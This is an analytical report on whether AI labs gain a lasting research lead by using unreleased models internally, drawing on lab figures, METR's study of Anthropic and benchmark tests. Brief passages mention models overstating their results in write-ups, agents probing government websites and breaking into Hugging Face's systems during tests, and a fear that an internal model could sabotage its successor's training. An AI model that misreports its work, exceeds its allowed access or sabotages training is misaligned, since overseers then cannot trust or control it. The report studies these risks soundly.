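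In September 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, said that Astra was probably "our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". Sottiaux wrote that OpenAI's productivity had risen so much that it had moved some plans forward by six months and would release products that autumn instead of in mid-2027. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes the statement and asks whether such a private lead "compounds faster than it diffuses". Three days after Sottiaux's post, when competitors had only just got access to Astra, OpenAI announced a mathematical proof by a next-generation model that it called significantly more capable than Astra.

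Sottiaux was promoting a product and describing some of OpenAI's product plans, which may have had a lot of slack. His statement doesn't mean that OpenAI's research as a whole got six months ahead of its rivals. A rough estimate gives a smaller benefit. The open-weight lag of eight points in four months implies that the best models improve by about two points a month on Epoch AI's index. A lab that uses a model three months before anyone else would then be six points ahead of a rival that relies on public models. If each point makes researchers 9% more productive, the lab's researchers would be about 1.7 times as productive as the rival's. Rivals with good unreleased models of their own would be less far behind.

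The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects labs to withhold more in future. In Patel (2026), *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the argument is that releasing a model will cost the leading lab more and bring it less:

- **More work.** To release a model, a lab has to build safeguards, prepare it for cloud partners, deal with lawyers and train it for tasks such as designing slides, none of which helps it build the next model.
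- **More opposition.** If each new release threatens more jobs, a lab may worry about how governments and the public will react, and prefer to improve its models behind closed doors.
- **Less reward.** A lab that expects to make far more money by reaching superintelligence first has less reason to care about sales of its current models.

These arguments are about incentives, but labs also have incentives to release their best models. Anthropic and OpenAI need revenue to pay for chips. A lab that held back its best model could lose customers to a rival that didn't, which would leave it with less money for research. Patel's argument is strongest for a lab so far ahead that its second-best model is still the best on the market.

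Safety concerns could have the same effect as commercial ones. Patel cites an Axios report from November 24, 2026, on the view that the labs' best internal models are already too powerful ever to release, or will be within months. Its proponents worry that a determined user could bypass a model's safeguards and build a biological weapon. Patel replies that a model too risky for the public is even riskier inside the lab, where it could sabotage its successor's training.

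Patel therefore proposes barring labs from using a model to build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. One aim is to prevent power from concentrating in the leading company. Rivals could then use the leader's newest AI for their own research before the leader did, much like the fast follower in Whitfill's objection. But Patel also thinks it might be sensible for public models to refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals can't use them for it. American rivals would lose that benefit too, though they could still see what the leader's model was capable of and might be able to distil some of its other abilities.

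### Labs that slow down on purpose

A leader can also give up part of its lead. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal security test. Other tests suggested that Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities. *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* (Hürriyet Daily News) reported that on August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models. It resumed some of this work but kept its largest planned run on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that the company moved resources to safety.

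The safeguards also require extra compute on an ongoing basis. Liu reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring its models adds about 20% to the compute they use while being monitored. Some commentators doubted OpenAI's reasons for the pause and suggested that a lab could use safety as an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab paused for safety or because a run went badly.

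The pause didn't immediately push OpenAI out of first place, since Astra came out about two weeks later and led Epoch AI's index in September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the pause would affect later releases instead. In late September OpenAI paused training again after finding that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on government websites. It expects to have to "hit pause" again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

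Anthropic announced two delays to its own work on November 30. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this period could grow. Anthropic also moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

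Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" given how close the American companies are. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he admits a tension in Anthropic's strategy. The company can do more to raise the industry's safety standards if it is ahead, but being ahead also speeds up the field.

Critics think the delays are too small to matter much. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, to estimate that the six-week delay in pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay and can use what they learn when the run starts. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it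 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumes that an AI that Anthropic can no longer stop is six generations of Claude away. Six waits of 14 days would then gain only 84 days, even if no progress happened during them. He also criticises Anthropic for being willing to wait longer only if its competitors do the same.

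Amodei wants a longer wait for everyone, and suggests that the law initially require 60 to 90 days. Lifland's model predicts that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. If every leading lab had to wait, their relative positions would stay much the same. If only American labs had to wait, Chinese developers, which CAISI found to be eight months behind, could make up about two of those months.

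## Lab records and experiments on AI doing AI research

A lab that keeps its best model to itself for a few months gains a research lead only if the model makes its researchers much more productive than researchers at rival labs. In 2026 the leading labs began publishing figures on how much of their research AI does. Outside groups have also tested AI on individual parts of research, from writing code to choosing experiments.

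### The labs' own figures

In September 2026 OpenAI described how its research staff use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code by themselves. Before June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000.

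By November, OpenAI put the median at $2,400 a day. The highest figure was about $23,000, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). A fourfold rise in two or three months roughly fits the trend in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

OpenAI also estimated how often the agents succeed. In October, working without help, they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They did best at monitoring training runs, with 79% success, and worst at writing the code that serves models to users, with 25%. In the six months before the September report, researchers stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

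OpenAI sells these agents, so it has a reason to make them look good. But it also published the failures, and at about the same time its chief scientist called on AI companies to slow down, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

Anthropic reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. It also reported that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

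Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to speed up the same training code for a small AI model as much as possible. The faster code must still pass the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warned that the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so a model that achieves a 52-fold speedup on this test won't make a real training run 52 times as fast.

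In another experiment, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, how to train a strong model well with only a weaker model to supervise it. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak model, and 100% meant doing as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

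To test Claude's judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had made a poor choice, and asked several models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of Anthropic's best model from November 2025 in 51% of cases, and those of Mythos Preview in 64%. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

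Google has published less, but the model card for Gemini 4, a document describing the model and its tests, includes some data on how AI performs in Google's own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) used these data to compare Google with OpenAI. His ratios imply that Google's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes, while OpenAI's reach the same rate on tasks that take about 12 minutes.

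### Why more code and more experiments may not mean more progress

A researcher who leaves the coding to AI still has to decide what to try, wait for the experiment and work out what the result means. If coding takes half of the researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the whole job becomes only about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this kind of limit, because people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

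A reader's comment on a post by Thomas Kwa, of the AI evaluation group METR, helps explain why it is hard to tell what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code means for research. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding became instant, they could only double their other work, so they could use only twice as much code. An eightfold rise means that AI has sped up the other work too, or that engineers now write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Anthropic gives examples of such code, including exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs.

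*Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) cites a similar result from ordinary software development. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI increased the number of lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on the number of software releases.

The number of experiments a lab runs is a closer measure of research progress than the amount of code it writes, but it also depends on how many chips the lab has. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026. OpenAI pointed out that its computing power had also grown a lot, and a lab with four times as many chips could run many more experiments without any help from AI. To separate the effect of AI from the effect of more chips, someone would have to compare researchers who use agents with researchers who have the same number of chips but don't use agents.

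In August, OpenAI limited work on its Astra model to more secure systems, and in the following week the number of chips used for models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers moved other experiments onto the freed chips, offsetting about 85% of the drop. They evidently had plenty of experiments waiting, which suggests that chips are scarcer than ideas for using them.

Asking researchers how much AI helps them doesn't solve the problem either. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded that it provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

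### METR's study of Anthropic

One can instead measure how fast the lab's models improve. METR (2026) noted in July that this requires separating AI's contribution from those of human researchers and training compute. The measurement also lags, because an improvement shows up only in a finished model.

METR tried this approach at Anthropic between August and October 2026. A team of about two and a half full-time staff interviewed some fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. They measured progress on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

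The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the scores. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggested this could be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other companies do.

According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the current rate is 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. METR was less sure what caused the first part of the speed-up, in late 2025, when other factors probably mattered more.

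Most of the evidence for these judgements is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it wanted to keep out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders therefore can't check METR's reasoning. But Anthropic's explanation suggests that it believes it has findings that its rivals lack and could use, which a decisive advantage would require.

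In its filing to go public, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy for dramatically accelerated progress. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Ajeya Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already passed an early warning threshold.

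### How much faster the researchers would have to work

If AI really doubled the speed of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra explains why in three steps:

1. **Software is only part of progress.** Effective compute also grows because labs buy more chips. If software used to supply half of the growth, it has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If it used to supply two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's contribution, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
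2. **Researchers are only part of software progress.** If work and chips for experiments matter equally, tripling research output with the same chips takes nine times as much work. Cotra's range therefore becomes four to nine times.
3. **Improvements get harder to find.** The lab uses up the easy ones sooner, so it needs still more work to keep up the new speed.

Cotra's estimate, which is very uncertain, is about ten times as much work per researcher. Anthropic's staff informally estimated a speed-up of about twelve times, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's figure but has the same weaknesses as other surveys.

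By the same reasoning, to match the rest of the world, one of the largest labs would probably need a fourfold to ninefold boost in research output that its rivals lack. The next table shows how much AI would have to speed up the work of the lab's researchers to produce that boost without extra chips.

| Boost in research output | If work counts for two thirds | If work and chips count equally | If work counts for one third |
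|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 8 times | 16 times | 64 times |
| 6 times | 15 times | 36 times | 216 times |
| 9 times | 27 times | 81 times | 729 times |

If a lab's researchers worked ten times as fast, its research output would rise about 3.2-fold, assuming their work and chips contribute equally. That would still be too little for even the largest labs, and it assumes that nobody else gets help from AI. If rivals' researchers worked five times as fast, the leader's output would rise only 1.4-fold relative to theirs.

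However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the speed-up from growing over the next year. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concluded that the pace of progress had roughly doubled without running into a shortage of chips for experiments, which rules out the most pessimistic views of that limit. He still thinks a shortage could slow progress later. He also notes that part of the recent acceleration came not from AI but from progress getting easier, particularly through reinforcement learning.

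### Tests of separate parts of research

Anthropic argues that AI rarely advances through sudden insights, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If so, AI that is good at choosing and running experiments could speed up research enormously even if it never had an important new idea. Several outside groups have tested these abilities separately.

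**Choosing experiments.** *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran every experiment, so a model couldn't do better just by writing better code. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts for comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task.

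A team that needs less than half as much computing to answer a question can run more than twice as many useful experiments on the chips it has, so a chip shortage would limit it less. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continued, a lab using a model three months ahead of its rivals' would have the equivalent of twice as many chips for experiments. But there were only eight tasks, and each began with a question that somebody else had chosen.

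**Inventing a method.** Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) asked models to come up with a training method as good as one people had recently invented. The two models in the main test hadn't seen the human method. They ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results can't show whether they could have invented it.

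**Carrying out a whole project.** In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions whose answers hadn't been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had studied the questions rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and the study came out in July, before several current models.

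METR defines a model's *time horizon* as how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers can be checked. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

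The models did much worse when METR asked them to design new tests for AI models, which is an important part of AI research. METR's staff didn't consider any of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by trial and error, which works best when a computer can check the answer. Choosing a research direction is harder to train this way because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

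The results are consistent if current AI is good at answering research questions but much worse at finding questions or methods that people haven't thought of. This weakness matters more if progress depends on new ideas. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, two ideas accounted for 88% of the efficiency gains, which makes invention look far more important than Anthropic suggests. But those ideas came years apart, so a lab with excellent AI engineers could pull ahead between major ideas, then lose its lead when somebody else has the next one.

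### Forecasts and usable task length

Five days after METR published its study of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All the authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab.

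Naam thinks such forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. He compared the labs' internal records with extrapolations that convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR's measure of task length. One extrapolation implied that the best models of September 2026 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. That is 133 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's agents completed at that rate, and 177 times as long as those Google's agents did. When he matched the extrapolation to the models the companies were using, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. He also found that the task length in OpenAI's records grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

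He attributes the difference mainly to the kinds of task involved. Evaluators prefer tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and these tend to have clear instructions. In real research, an agent may have to work out what the researcher meant, use badly documented tools or deal with mislabelled data.

Comparing task lengths at 80% success makes the difference look especially large. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, so the tasks they complete half the time probably take a person around two or three hours. METR's figure for 50% success is up to 27 hours, about ten times as long. METR's measurement is also lower than the extrapolation Naam criticises, because a model that completes 27-hour tasks only half the time can reach 80% success only on shorter tasks.

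Critics of Naam's article pointed out that some of the tasks inside the labs may also have been impossible. If 15% of requests fail regardless of length, because the instructions are wrong or a system is down, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which it will manage only on very short tasks. The 80% figure would then depend on how the labs work as well as how capable their AI is.

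An agent can be useful before it is reliable. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, the agent has a 46% chance of getting it right, and the result takes 20 minutes to check. On average, this saves the researcher about an hour. If checking takes an hour and a half, delegating the task wastes time. Agents that are reliable only on short tasks could therefore still speed up work a lot where results are easy to check, such as making code run faster. They are less likely to be able to do research almost by themselves, because errors would build up over a long project if nobody caught them.

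Another objection to Naam is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. The internal data he uses come from those two companies, while METR's estimate of a doubling is for Anthropic. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't directly test whether it is far ahead.

### Whether rivals get the same boost

Public models provide an indirect test. If Anthropic had progressed at 1.9 times the old rate since October 2025 while OpenAI stayed at the old rate, Anthropic would have gained about ten months on OpenAI by September 2026. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index show no such gain. Between early February and September, the top score among Anthropic's public models rose by about nine points and the top score among OpenAI's by about ten, a difference well within the index's margin of error.

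The simplest explanation is that both labs sped up. This is consistent with their internal records, which show that Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code by May 2026 and that OpenAI's agents began working more hours than its people that summer. Google doesn't seem far behind on the one measure that allows a comparison. If usable task length doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizon does, the difference between 9 and 12 minutes would amount to a lag of about six weeks. The lag would be longer at the slower growth rate Naam found inside OpenAI, and the two companies may have measured success differently.

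Anthropic could also be hiding a lead by keeping its best models private. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that including recent internal models raises the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. The increase is fairly small, but it affects the argument. The public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Mythos appeared, followed by progress at the old rate, while the internal models fit a lasting acceleration better.

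A rival can rent a lab's released models for its own research if the lab allows it, but cost may be a bigger obstacle than access. Z.ai, for example, had about 650 research staff in mid-2025. If each used as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher did by November 2026, the bill at list prices would be about $400 million a year, nearly twice what Z.ai spent on all its research compute in the year to June 2025. OpenAI pays only what it costs to run its own models, which is presumably much less than the list price.

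Open-weight models are cheaper, but using an older model makes research less efficient. If an open-weight model were four months behind at choosing experiments, and efficiency doubled every three months, its user would need about 2.5 times as much computing power to learn the same things. A team already short of chips would find it hard to get the extra computing power.

The leading labs can also use far more AI than their customers. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, put the difference in compute at something like 10,000-fold. His figure is a loose comparison with ordinary users, and another large lab could close much of the gap. Mink, in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, argues that early access and large budgets for running AI could reinforce each other. A lab would first use a new model while nobody else had it, then keep getting more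 out of it than poorer rivals after its release. This would increase the few richest labs' lead over everyone else, but not over each other.

No outside group has measured the speed-up at two labs using the same method. METR's study covers only Anthropic, and OpenAI's records include no controlled comparison with a competitor. No one has also published an experiment in which similar teams do the same research with equal numbers of chips, one using a lab's unreleased model and the other using the best model on the market. Such an experiment would measure the advantage a leader gets from its unreleased model. For now, outsiders can only infer that advantage from test scores, and a two-point difference could mean anything from a slightly more helpful assistant to one that can take over a kind of work the other model can't do at all.
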